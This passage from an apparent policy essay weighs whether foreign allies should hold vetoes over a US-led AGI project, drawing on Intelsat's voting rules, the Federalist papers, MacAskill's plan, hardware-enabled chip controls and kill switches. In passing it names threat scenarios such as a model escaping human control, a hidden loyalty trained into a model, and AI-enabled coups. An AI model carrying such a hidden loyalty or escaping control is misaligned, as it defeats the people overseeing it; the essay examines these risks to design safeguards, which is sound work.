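Some of the delay could come from holdouts. In a review of Tsebelis's *Veto Players* for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger describes a veto as a kind of option, a valuable right that its holder can trade for political favours. An ally might think a new security rule for an AGI project is sensible and still refuse to approve it until Washington lowered a tariff on cars.

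The other members could not easily tell a veto threat made to win concessions from a sincere objection. According to Buchanan and Tullock, people who bargain over a shared gain try to hide how much they want the agreement, because looking reluctant brings better terms. The time they spend bargaining adds nothing to the total gain, since one member's extra share is another's loss. An emergency could make the problem worse. If each day without a decision does the United States serious harm, it will concede more for a quick yes, so an ally has more reason to ask for something.

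But a side payment might settle the matter within hours. If the ally wants a tariff cut and the president can promise one by telephone, the trade may be faster than an argument about the model's safety. Buchanan and Tullock expect rational parties to reach agreement eventually, because they still have something to gain until they do. They add that bargaining may use up more than the agreement is worth.

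A project could reduce the problem by fixing compensation in advance, for instance by promising every member a set share of computing power whenever an emergency shutdown interrupts its services. It could also divide a large decision into small ones, such as ten small increases in capacity instead of one large one. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people have little reason to haggle when little is at stake in each exchange. But the project would then need its members' consent ten times, which suits a building programme better than an emergency.

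### Waiting for the other side to give way

Delay can occur even when everyone agrees that something must change and nobody wants an unrelated favour. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explained why governments let large deficits and high inflation continue for years when all sides know that the policy cannot last. They described a war of attrition in which each group hopes that another will give in first and bear most of the burden of the remedy, so all of them continue to suffer from the delay.

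France in the 1920s is their main example. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, Socialists preferred taxes on wealth, and both voted the plan down. For about eighteen months nothing was done, while inflation rose and money left the country. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924 but brought only temporary relief. A programme much like it finally brought lasting success in 1926. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but the Conservatives were dominant there and put the budget in order quickly.

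In the model there are two groups, and neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other. Each group waits as long as the expected gain from waiting a little longer exceeds the cost. At the moment when a group gives in, the two are equal:

*h* × (2*α* − 1)/*r* = *γ*(*θ* + ½ − *α*)

Here *h* is the rate at which the other group is likely to concede, *α* is the share of the new taxes that the loser will pay, and *r* is the interest rate. On the right, *γ* is the share of government spending that harmful taxes such as inflation cover during the delay, and *θ* measures how much those taxes hurt the group. After the size of the debt cancels out, the left side is the expected gain from waiting and the right side is the loss from waiting.

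Suppose two governments agree that an AGI project must take a faulty model out of use, but one of them has to give up the model's services first, at a loss of 10 units. If each government loses 1 unit per week of delay, it will hold out as long as it thinks the other has at least a 10 per cent chance of giving in during the next week. If each loses 5 units per week, it will hold out only if it thinks that chance is at least 50 per cent.

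The model also predicts when delay should be short. If both sides would bear equal shares of the burden (*α* = ½), neither gains by waiting, so they settle at once. If everyone knows which side suffers more from the delay, that side gives in immediately. The more harm waiting does, the sooner the sides agree. A danger that threatened all members equally and visibly should therefore produce a quick decision, even among governments with vetoes.

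But members may not feel the danger equally. Alesina and Drazen expect countries to wait longer when they have ways of living with inflation, such as wages that rise automatically with prices. By analogy, an ally that had strong computer defences, or doubted the warnings about an AI model, could wait while others were at risk. Alesina and Drazen also suggest that countries will act sooner when their institutions make it harder for opposing groups to veto a remedy, but they offer this as an interpretation of their model and do not test it.

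Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control when the executive faced fewer constraints, which fits the complaint about vetoes. But governments were also more likely to act during a crisis, which suggests that pressure can overcome a deadlock. Neither finding shows whether governments could agree within hours, because budget disputes last for months or years.

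### A rival that keeps working

Delay in a budget dispute mostly harms the parties and their own country. An AGI project might also have an outside competitor. While the project's members negotiated, that competitor could train a stronger model or take fewer precautions in order to catch up.

Suppose the project is a year ahead of its nearest rival and makes twelve major decisions, each requiring ten days of consultation. If work stops every time, the consultations take 120 days, about a third of the lead. If the project is only three months ahead, they take more than the whole lead. A government that expected this might stop consulting its allies or cut back on safety tests to make up the time.

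A joint project would still have rivals. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union built its own satellite network, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat, and that several other countries launched national or regional systems. He thinks rivals would also have reasons to continue their own AGI work under his investor-owned model, although owning shares in the leading company might make them hurry less.

The best reply is that allies could lengthen the lead. MacAskill argues that if they pool money, chips and talent, the project may be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. A project with a two-year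 lead could wait the 120 days and still be well ahead.

Allies might not add that much. Bostrom doubts that any CERN-like project feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead, unless the capable countries also agreed to stop their own projects. Because American companies have the advantage in money and computing power, the allies' main contribution might be a secure supply of chips and chipmaking machines. A rival could also erase a lead of any length overnight by stealing the model weights, as in Aschenbrenner's example.

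The calculation also assumes that work stops during each consultation, but engineers can often keep testing a model while governments discuss whether to deploy it. The time lost would depend on what the project does by default while it waits for a decision.

### An adversary that needs only one government

A foreign veto might also let an adversary paralyse the project. If every ally can block a decision, a hostile state can stop it by persuading, threatening or bribing just one of them. It might, for example, want to prevent the project from deploying a model that finds and repairs weaknesses in the allies' computer networks.

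The risk grows with the number of vetoes. Suppose there are eight allies and an adversary has a 5 per cent chance of swaying each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it sways at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. If it needed to sway at least four, the chance would be about 1 in 2,700. That second figure is too low for real allies, because the same threat to cut off trade or energy could move several at once, and an adversary would concentrate on the weakest. Even so, swaying four governments would be harder than swaying one.

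Absorption does not remove this danger. In the earlier example on a line, the United States could get an increase of 6 gigawatts because the most reluctant ally had its ideal point at 3. If an adversary moved that ally's ideal point to 2, the United States could get an increase of only 4. The adversary could work on just the ally that was already closest to refusing.

Bostrom's rule for the keys, under which no single foreign country can halt the project, would prevent this. So would a qualified majority with enough substitutes, or a veto that lapsed after a fixed time. Each would also make it easier to override an ally with a sincere objection.

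There is no direct evidence about how often adversaries would succeed, and additional vetoes can also hinder them. An adversary that wanted the project to do something new and harmful, such as relax its protection of the weights, would need every government with a veto to accept that decision.

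## The case that foreign vetoes are worth the delay

Defenders of foreign vetoes can accept that allies would slow an AGI project down and would sometimes stop it from doing something useful, but they would argue that preventing a few very harmful decisions is worth it. Americans used the same argument to defend their own constitution, long before AI.

### Blocking good measures to stop bad ones

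In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to return a bill to Congress, where it then needs two thirds of each house to become law. He told critics that the president didn't have to be wiser than the legislature for this power to be useful. Legislators sometimes act out of haste, faction or love of power, and the same fault is unlikely to affect every part of a government at the same time and on the same subject. By this reasoning, an ally's veto over an AGI project could be useful even if the ally understood AGI no better than the US government does, provided that the two governments made different mistakes.

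Hamilton admitted that a power to block bad laws is also a power to block good ones. He accepted this because he thought American laws were too numerous and changed too often, so keeping things as they were would usually do more good than harm. Whether allies should have vetoes over an AGI project depends on how often they would block abusive and sound decisions, and how much each decision matters. Suppose the project considers two abusive major proposals and 98 sound ones, and the allies block one of the abusive proposals and ten of the sound ones. The vetoes are then worth having if an abusive decision does more than ten times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. A permanent seizure of power would do that much harm, though few ordinary laws would.

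This calculation leaves out the proposals that a veto deters. Hamilton expected much of the presidential veto's effect to go unnoticed, because people with bad aims would hold back if they feared opposition from someone they could not control. Similarly, an official who wanted an AI model to put the president's orders above the law might drop the idea if Japan and Canada had to approve the model's instructions.

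James Madison made a similar case for the Senate in *The Federalist 62* (1788). He argued that if two bodies must agree, one ambitious or corrupt body cannot usurp power alone, and that the two are less likely to conspire the more they differ. A foreign government should therefore be a better check than a second American committee appointed by the same president. Madison also conceded that such a check could sometimes do harm.

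Hamilton was much more hostile to vetoes held by a small minority. *The Federalist 22* (1787) attacks the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, which required nine of the thirteen states to agree on the most important measures. When other states failed to attend, Delaware and Rhode Island, about a sixtieth of the Union, could stop Congress from acting. Hamilton called the rule a poison and argued that, because a government has to act in an emergency, a stubborn minority can force the majority to accept its terms.

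The two essays are consistent because a two-thirds vote can override the president's veto but could not override the small states' veto. Hamilton thought an official would more readily use a veto that could be overridden, since others would share responsibility for the result. A small ally might likewise be afraid to block Washington alone but willing to vote against it along with three others. The constitutional argument is therefore a better argument for a rule like MacAskill's, which requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, than for a separate veto for every ally.

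### Promises that one party cannot revoke

A veto can also benefit the party it restrains by making that party's promises believable. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, illustrated this with the English government's borrowing. In 1617 King James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but repeatedly made the lenders renew the loan, and they did not get their money back until 1628.

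A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay. But North and Weingast argue that he cares little about future loans when his survival is at stake, as in a major war. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and its members included people with wealth to protect. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan.

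Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing would normally push rates up, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government more.

The United States would have a similar problem with its allies. Under MacAskill's plan, they would stop training frontier models and help supply the project with chips, in return for a share of the profits and some influence. Once the project had built AGI, the United States would need them much less, and its reputation would restrain it no better than a king's did in wartime. If the allies could veto changes to the terms, they would have more reason to contribute. MacAskill also expects skilled people from other countries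 to be nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant. A veto could therefore make up for some of the delay it causes by bringing in talent and chips that the project would otherwise lack.

Economic historians dispute the English evidence. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British interest rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that something other than Parliament was driving them. They report in another version of the paper that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after 1688. Gary Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 on partly different grounds, arguing that Parliament gained new control over taxes, government debt and the king's ministers. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million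 a year between 1665 and 1685, and had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. The government wanted the money for war with France, but that doesn't explain why Parliament was now so willing to grant it.

Parliament also had advantages that allies would lack. It had already helped to remove two kings, and it could offer William the taxes he needed for his war. North and Weingast add that the Crown would probably have won the earlier civil war with a standing army. An AGI that could replace soldiers would give whoever controlled it the equivalent of a standing army, so the allies would need to secure their veto before the project succeeded.

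### People who bear the cost without a vote

An American president answers to American voters, but a reckless decision about AGI could do just as much harm in Britain or Japan. Suppose deploying a model early would bring the United States a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 6, and bring its allies no gain and an expected loss of 8. A president who counted only Americans would go ahead for a net gain of 4, although the countries together would lose 4. An ally with a veto could block the deployment or insist on safeguards first. The veto protects the ally from what Buchanan and Tullock call external costs.

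Madison doubted that small states needed the protection of an equal vote in the Senate. It would be more rational, he wrote, if they shared interests that the large states did not and those interests were in particular danger. The allies of an AGI superpower would probably meet that condition, since all of them would risk becoming dependent on one country for their security and much of their income.

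But a veto protects only those who hold it. MacAskill acknowledges that his nine founding members are unrepresentative and that this is unjust to most of the world's population. As long as they did not train frontier models, countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have no power to enforce that promise. They could also lose out if a cautious ally vetoed a useful model, such as one that would have sped up the search for a malaria vaccine.

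### Having to ask

A government that needs foreign consent has to explain what it wants to do and why. That explanation alone could make abuse harder, because many of the schemes in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* depend on secrecy. The paper recommends that AI projects tell trusted outsiders, including allied countries where possible, what their systems can do, how they use their computing power and what behaviour they train into their models. It also recommends that several government bodies, and ideally allied nations, oversee any centralised project.

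Allies could receive information without having a veto, but without one they might find it hard to insist on receiving it. Cox's account of England suggests why. Parliament put time limits on the taxes it granted, so the king had to keep coming back for more. William III received the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, then a year. By Cox's estimate, the revenue Parliament could cut off was worth about 7 per cent of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69 per cent under William and Mary. Parliament also began to audit spending more often and to specify more closely what the money was for. Cox argues that both efforts would have been wasted if Parliament had been unable to punish a king who ignored them.

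Allies with only a right to information might receive a vague report after the project had already deployed a model. With a veto, they could withhold consent until their own experts had examined the model. The experts might still miss a hidden loyalty, which would not appear in the documents that Washington submitted. The allies would also learn little about plans that did not need their approval.

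### Whether a coalition is safer than one democracy

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. He expects each member to fear that the others could disempower it, so the members will probably demand checks and balances when they set up the project. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, which makes the median leader of a coalition much less likely to want it than a leader chosen at random.

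If each of nine leaders has a 10 per cent chance of wanting autocratic power, a project under any one of them has a 10 per cent chance of being led by someone who wants it. The median leader wants such power only if at least five of the nine do. If their chances are independent, the probability of that is about 1 in 1,100.

But the leaders' chances of wanting autocratic power are probably not independent. A war, an economic crisis or a political movement that crosses borders can bring similar politicians to power in several countries at once. Suppose such a shock happens one time in ten and raises every leader's chance to 40 per cent, and the chance is otherwise just under 7 per cent. Each leader's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the probability that at least five of them want autocratic power rises to about 1 in 37. The coalition is still safer than a single leader, but by much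 less than if the chances were independent.

AGI could itself be a shock of this kind. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, a leader's respect for democracy today is weak evidence of how he would behave with AGI within reach, and several leaders might be tempted at the same time. A veto that removed the opportunity could stop some of them from forming the ambition at all.

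MacAskill offers no data on what leaders want. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* cites a survey of citizens in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. This supports choosing democracies as members, but a party can sometimes win a parliamentary majority with little more than 31 per cent support.

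The median leader also has less power under MacAskill's own plan than the argument implies. The United States could settle everyday matters alone and would need the support of at least five of the eight allies only for major decisions. An American president with autocratic aims would have an incentive to pursue them through appointments, contracts and other matters that count as routine.

The argument from mutual fear is more robust because it does not depend on the leaders valuing democracy. Even an ambitious autocrat in an allied country would have reason to stop an American rival from gaining sole control of AGI. This motive protects each country's independence, but it does not guarantee that the allies will care how the US government treats its own citizens.

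### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Delay is easiest to justify before a decision that nobody can reverse. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that coup leaders could replace even their closest supporters with loyal AI systems and stay in power indefinitely. If AI had given their country dominance over all others, they might effectively control the rest of the world too.

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, which a month of consultation with allies would reveal. If the model is sound, it brings a gain of 5 units a month, so deploying it a month earlier, without the consultation, brings an expected gain of 90 per cent of 5, or 4.5 units. If it is flawed, it does 20 units of harm in the first month. If the project can then withdraw it, the expected harm is 10 per cent of 20, or 2 units. This is less than the expected gain, so deploying at once is better than consulting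 first.

Suppose that nobody can withdraw the model, perhaps because others have copied its weights, and that the harm continues at the same rate for fifty years. The total harm is then 12,000 units and the expected harm is 1,200, compared with the same gain of 4.5 units. Waiting is now far better, although the model is no more likely to be flawed than before. At these rates, a month's delay is worthwhile whenever the harm would last longer than about two and a quarter months.

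The example assumes the consultation reveals the flaw. If the allies only argued about money for a month, the project would face the same gamble afterwards. The example also assumes nothing irreversible can happen during the wait. If a thief is copying the weights, or a model is escaping human control, waiting may cause the permanent loss. The argument from irreversibility therefore favours a veto over releasing weights or handing weapons to an AI system, but counts against a veto over shutting a system down.

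Some decisions about the project's own rules could be just as permanent. One of MacAskill's aims for the project is to avoid such decisions where possible, and his draft treaty makes the governing arrangement temporary. One reason to do this, given in *AGI and World Government*, is that people will know more later and could use AGI to help them think. A veto would help stop one government from making its advantage permanent. But if each ally could also block the renegotiated terms, the first arrangement might become permanent by accident unless the treaty gave it an end date.

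### Whose interests the allies would protect

The main objection to relying on allies is that their governments represent their own citizens and not Americans. Hamilton imagined the United States fighting a war alongside an ally that wanted to keep fighting for its own ends after Americans needed peace. He feared that such an ally would bribe enough legislators to block a treaty. An ally with a veto could block the treaty without bribing anyone. An ally that relied on the AGI project for its defence might refuse to let the project withdraw a military model that had become dangerous to Americans. It could also block something American voters had clearly chosen.

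A defender can reply that allies could block American decisions but not make them. Congress, the courts and elections would still protect Americans, and the foreign check would matter most if those had failed. It could work even if the allies did not care about Americans, as long as the same abuse threatened them too.

Allies might also approve an abuse because they profit from it. David Stasavage's *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2002), a reply to North and Weingast, shows how this can happen. Most members of the English Parliament after 1688 were landowners, who paid taxes to service the government's debt and could have gained from a default. Stasavage argues that lenders were safe mainly when the Whig party was strong, because Whig landowners supported them in return for the lenders' votes on religion and foreign policy. When the rival Tories came to power in 1710, the formal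 vetoes stayed the same, but interest rates on new government loans rose and the Bank of England's share price fell by 20 per cent in about four months. In France, one proposal in 1715 to limit the king's power was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

Some allies could be in the landowners' position. As part-owners of the project under MacAskill's plan, they would profit if it overcharged the rest of the world or cut safety to earn more. The prize might also be so large that an autocrat could buy their consent and keep most of it. If sole control of AGI were worth 1,000 to an American autocrat and each of five allies would accept 20, he could pay all five and keep 900. Choosing members with different interests would make such a bargain harder to reach, as Madison's reasoning suggests, but it would also slow honest agreement.

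The allies have some protection here. An autocrat about to escape every check could not credibly promise to pay them afterwards, because nobody could make him keep his word. Allies who understood this would refuse or demand payment in advance, and perhaps no advance payment could compensate them for losing their independence. This does not protect against smaller abuses that leave the allies' power intact, such as using AI to spy on the president's domestic opponents. The autocrat would still need the allies' consent next year, so they could trust him to pay.

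## The case for a limited veto

The rules of an AGI project could limit which decisions foreign allies can veto, how many allies must object together and how long their objection holds. They could also let allies block new activities but not decisions to stop existing ones. People who favour such limits take seriously both the fear of an American seizure of power and the worry about delay, and they want to keep the veto for the few decisions where the risk of a seizure of power matters more. Intelsat worked under rules of this kind, and several writers on AI have drafted others in enough detail to check.

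### Intelsat's sixty-day clause

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that the estimate counted long-distance calls within the United States, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which inflated the American share. New members could dilute that share, but never below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass against American wishes.

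However, the United States could not settle everything alone. The treaty required Intelsat's governing committee to seek unanimity and, failing that, to decide by majority (FCDO 1966). On fourteen matters, the votes in favour also had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 points, so it needed partners. These matters included the type of satellite system, standards for ground stations, the main categories of the budget and the price of using a satellite.

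For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points. The United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who held nearly all the remaining votes, about 31 points. The United States needed some European votes at first, but after 60 days the votes of the other three allies were enough. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch contract for two months but not block it permanently, and the United States still needed votes from other members.

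The lower requirement applied to decisions that Intelsat could not do without. Its members could have managed for a while without a new standard for ground stations, but the whole system would have stopped without a budget or launches.

An expiring veto like this one limits what a holdout can demand. Suppose a decision is worth 100 units to the United States and each day of delay reduces that value by 1 unit. An ally with a permanent veto can demand almost 100 units in return for its consent. If the veto lapses after 60 days, the United States loses only 60 units by waiting, so it will concede no more than that. If the veto lapses after ten days, the limit is 10 units. But in an emergency, each day of delay might reduce the value by 20 units. The decision would then be worthless after five days, so a 60-day veto would be as strong as a permanent one.

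An expiring veto also gives little protection against someone who can wait. An official who wanted to make an AGI loyal to the president could propose the change, let the 60 days run out and go ahead. The allies would get two months' warning, which might help if they had another way to respond.

According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously, so the members may rarely or never have invoked the clause. They may have agreed about satellites, or the Europeans may have settled early because they knew they would lose after two months. Either way, the rule did not paralyse Intelsat, which reached every continent within five years. This record is much weaker evidence about whether the Europeans could have stopped the United States from doing something they feared, because the armed forces built separate satellite systems and Intelsat's decisions were mostly commercial.

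The Europeans' position could also weaken as Intelsat grew. Newcomers could hold up to 17 per cent of the votes, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. At that limit the Europeans would have had about 26 points. If none of the newcomers was European, the members outside Europe and the United States would have had about 24, well over the 12.5 required. With their support, the United States could have avoided even the sixty-day delay. An AGI project that sold votes to new members could weaken its founders' veto in the same way, without anyone amending the rule.

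The 1964 rules were temporary. The United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms and promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped American votes at 40 per cent and ended the American company's management of the system. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project includes a similar promise, but the new terms might come as late as five years after AGI. The American lead could have grown by then, and Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. An ally that accepted a weak veto now in return for a stronger one later might never receive the stronger one.

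### The arithmetic of MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan for Forethought limits the allies' veto to a list of major decisions. The list covers choosing a company to build the AI, deploying it, releasing its weights, changing the treaty, transferring inventions to private firms, and excluding a country that wants to join. Each decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The allies' power under this rule depends on who buys the shares.

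The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train their own frontier models. Countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries can vote.

The plan does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15 per cent. They could do so in proportion to their voting weights in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as listed in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026). Japan would then have about 4.0 per cent of the project, Germany 3.5, Britain 2.7, Canada 1.5, the Netherlands 1.2, South Korea 1.1, Australia 0.9 and New Zealand 0.2. Australia and New Zealand would not get board seats, which require more than 1 per cent of the investment.

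If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders have only a third of a percentage point more than they need, so on these figures New Zealand is the only ally whose vote the United States would not need. Unless countries outside the founding group voted in favour, Australia could block a decision with its 0.9 per cent, just as the United States could with its 52 per cent.

The allies' position changes completely if companies buy the open shares. The table shows how many votes the United States would need from others if the reserved 10 per cent carries votes.

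| Who holds the open 23 per cent | Equity with votes | Two thirds of it | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Countries 12, companies 11 | 89 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| Countries 2, companies 21 | 79 | 52.7 | 0.7 |
| Companies only | 77 | 51.3 | none |

In the last row, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and meets the two-thirds requirement alone. It reaches two-thirds once 22 per cent of the equity has no vote. It would also meet the requirement alone on the project's first day if unsold shares did not count.

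The only check on the United States would then be the need for six founders to agree. The United States would need the support of five of its eight allies, so any four could block it. This is a reasonable safeguard, since no single ally could hold up the project and an adversary would have to win over four governments to do so. The requirement would also prevent the United States from bypassing its allies with the votes of a newcomer, such as a rich country that had bought most of the open shares.

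But the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. If companies held the open shares, the United States could decide alone to deploy a model, release its weights or loosen the limits on whom the AI obeys. It could also amend the treaty, including its list of major decisions. The omission may be an oversight, and MacAskill expects many of the draft's details to be wrong, but as written the treaty could leave other countries with no veto.

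Intelsat's rule avoided this weakness by requiring a margin above the largest member's votes, so the United States always needed partners, however many votes there were in total. An AGI project could copy it by requiring, for each major decision, votes worth at least 6 points from founders other than the United States. With the shares above, no two allies could block a decision, but Japan, Germany and Britain together could.

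The IMF needs 85 per cent of the votes for some important decisions, so the United States, with 16.49 per cent, can block them alone. Petróczy measures members' power with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's departure would turn a winning group into a losing one. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the United States has 23.26 per cent of the power, far more than its share of the votes. At 85 per cent it has only 2.90 per cent, the same as Japan, China and Germany, because losing any large member would usually take a group that barely reaches the threshold back below it. The index treats every combination of countries as equally likely, which is unrealistic among allies, but it explains why a high threshold gives a medium-sized country much more influence than its share of the votes. Petróczy adds that a threshold is easier to change than the votes, which usually reflect money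 or earlier agreements.

### Acting first and seeking consent later

Another approach lets officials act at once and lets governments object afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes such a rule in a draft treaty. The treaty would halt the development of more capable AI instead of creating a joint project, but it faces the same problem because its council begins with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

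The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²². If researchers discovered a method that needed only a third as much computation, a run just below the ban threshold could produce a model that would previously have needed about three times that threshold. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, could lower the limit that day if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either government could refuse approval.

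Delay therefore helps the objectors here, whereas under Intelsat's clause 60 days of disagreement weakened them. After 30 days of disagreement, the person who acted loses, so a government that wanted the looser limit back would only have to withhold its approval for a month.

The draft is unclear about whether a government could veto an urgent change within the thirty days. It gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues comment that rapid decisions must survive such a veto. If a government could use it on the first day, the thirty-day period would offer no protection. It is also unclear from the article on urgent changes whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. If he could, he might keep a rule in force indefinitely without the council's approval. The council can recall him, but it decides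 by consensus, so one government could probably keep him in office.

The same treaty makes it harder to start training than to stop it. Before a monitored run can begin, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing. If the run later shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause without asking either government first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a comparable arrangement for a project run by the United States alone. An expert board would have to approve the training of new models, but either technical staff or the project's leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

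An allied project could adopt both ideas. Its director could tighten a security rule or stop a run immediately, and the allies could review the decision within a month. If they disagreed, the project would have lost some time. The same procedure would be dangerous for releasing a model's weights or giving a model control of weapons, because it might be too late to reverse the decision by the time the allies objected.

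A review period could be much shorter than thirty days if information reached the allies quickly. The American government built a system in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar link to eight foreign leaders could conceivably allow a review within a day or two, though they might still need their own experts to understand what the warning meant.

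### Chips that need renewed consent

The rules so far depend on people obeying them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the consent requirement into the hardware. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would enforce rules about what the chip may do. The processor might, for instance, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. A group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would have to sign any new rules with their cryptographic keys.

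The rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a clock on the device would enforce the deadline. If the approvers had not signed new rules by then, the chip would lock or switch to a more restrictive baseline.

If the rules expire, a refusal to sign new ones leads to the lock or the baseline, which favours the most cautious approver. If the rules lasted for ever, a government that disliked a proposed restriction could refuse to sign it and carry on under the lenient rules. Aarne and Petrie note that the approver most willing to take risks would then largely determine the risk for everyone. Parliament used expiry in a similar way on William III when it put time limits on the taxes it granted him.

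One approving government could exploit this by threatening to shut down every chip unless the others met its demands. The threat would be worse if that government had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because refusing to sign would then shut down its rivals' chips but not its own.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring every signature for new rules but a smaller number, such as a majority, to extend existing ones. In a project with nine founders, five could keep the chips running while all nine argued about changes. The number needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. Chips could prove which rules they were running, but the government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing. If seven signatures were needed,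 three governments could refuse to extend the rules until they got what they wanted.

One argument for accepting the veto is that further AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the main parties. The veto would apply to chips used for research. If governments deadlocked, chips that run existing services would fall back on a baseline that allowed most uses except research. A hospital could keep its diagnostic model while governments disagreed about training the next one. This would remove much of the harm a deadlock could do, since people would lose future improvements but not services they already relied on.

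The baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. A chip would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, and whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what people do with the result. Older chips without the secure processor would also remain outside the system.

Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The project would begin with strict limits and relax them as it gathered evidence that particular uses were safe. Members would not have to worry that others might later impose abusive restrictions. But the project could not tighten the rules if it discovered a new danger, so a ratchet is risky unless the first rules are very strict.

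Even without a ratchet, hardware approval is slow to respond. Rules that last three months require at least four negotiations a year, and between negotiations every approver must sign before a new restriction takes effect. If a model escaped human control in the second week of a three-month period, the project would need some other way to stop it.

### Shutdown switches

The kill switches in MacAskill's plan are one-way vetoes, meant to let any founder stop the data centres without asking the others. An ally that feared an American seizure of power could act within minutes, and no ally could use its switch to keep a dangerous system running, so the objection about delay in emergencies does not apply.

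A switch also lets an ally turn equipment off, which a share of ownership does not. Intelsat's members, for example, owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid, according to the treaty text in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library. MacAskill would put half the project's computing power outside the United States, so the allies would also have physical possession of some data centres. His draft treaty includes this division but not the switches.

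The plan leaves open who could turn the system back on. If one founder can stop the project and restarting it needs everyone's consent, that founder can end it permanently. If restarting needs only a simple majority of votes, the United States can immediately restart it alone, and the switch achieves very little. One answer, inferred here from the other drafts, is a stop that expires. A single founder's stop might last three days, and extending it to a month might need the support of two others. That would give the allies time to examine an alarming model without letting any one of them end the project.

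The harm from a needless stop would grow as people came to depend on AGI. In the early years, a stop might delay training by a few days. Later it could interrupt power grids, hospitals and air defences, so a government that was careless or bribed by an enemy could do great damage. An American president would probably not rely on a system for the country's defence if any of eight foreign leaders could switch it off. Bostrom's arrangement, in which several countries must act together, avoids this problem but makes the response slower. Another solution would be to limit the switches to training and research, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for their veto.

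A switch also cannot stop a copy of the model from running somewhere else. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would help, but somebody has to unlock the model to use it. From then on, the protection depends on whether the data centre can prevent its operators from copying the weights.

### Which decisions count as major

The chief objection to a limited veto is that the members will argue about its limits. If the United States can take ordinary decisions alone but needs its allies' consent for major ones, it has a reason to call a decision ordinary. Deployment is on MacAskill's list, but the term is ambiguous. Giving a model to ten thousand government employees might count as a deployment or a test, and so might using it inside the project, where it could help design its successor.

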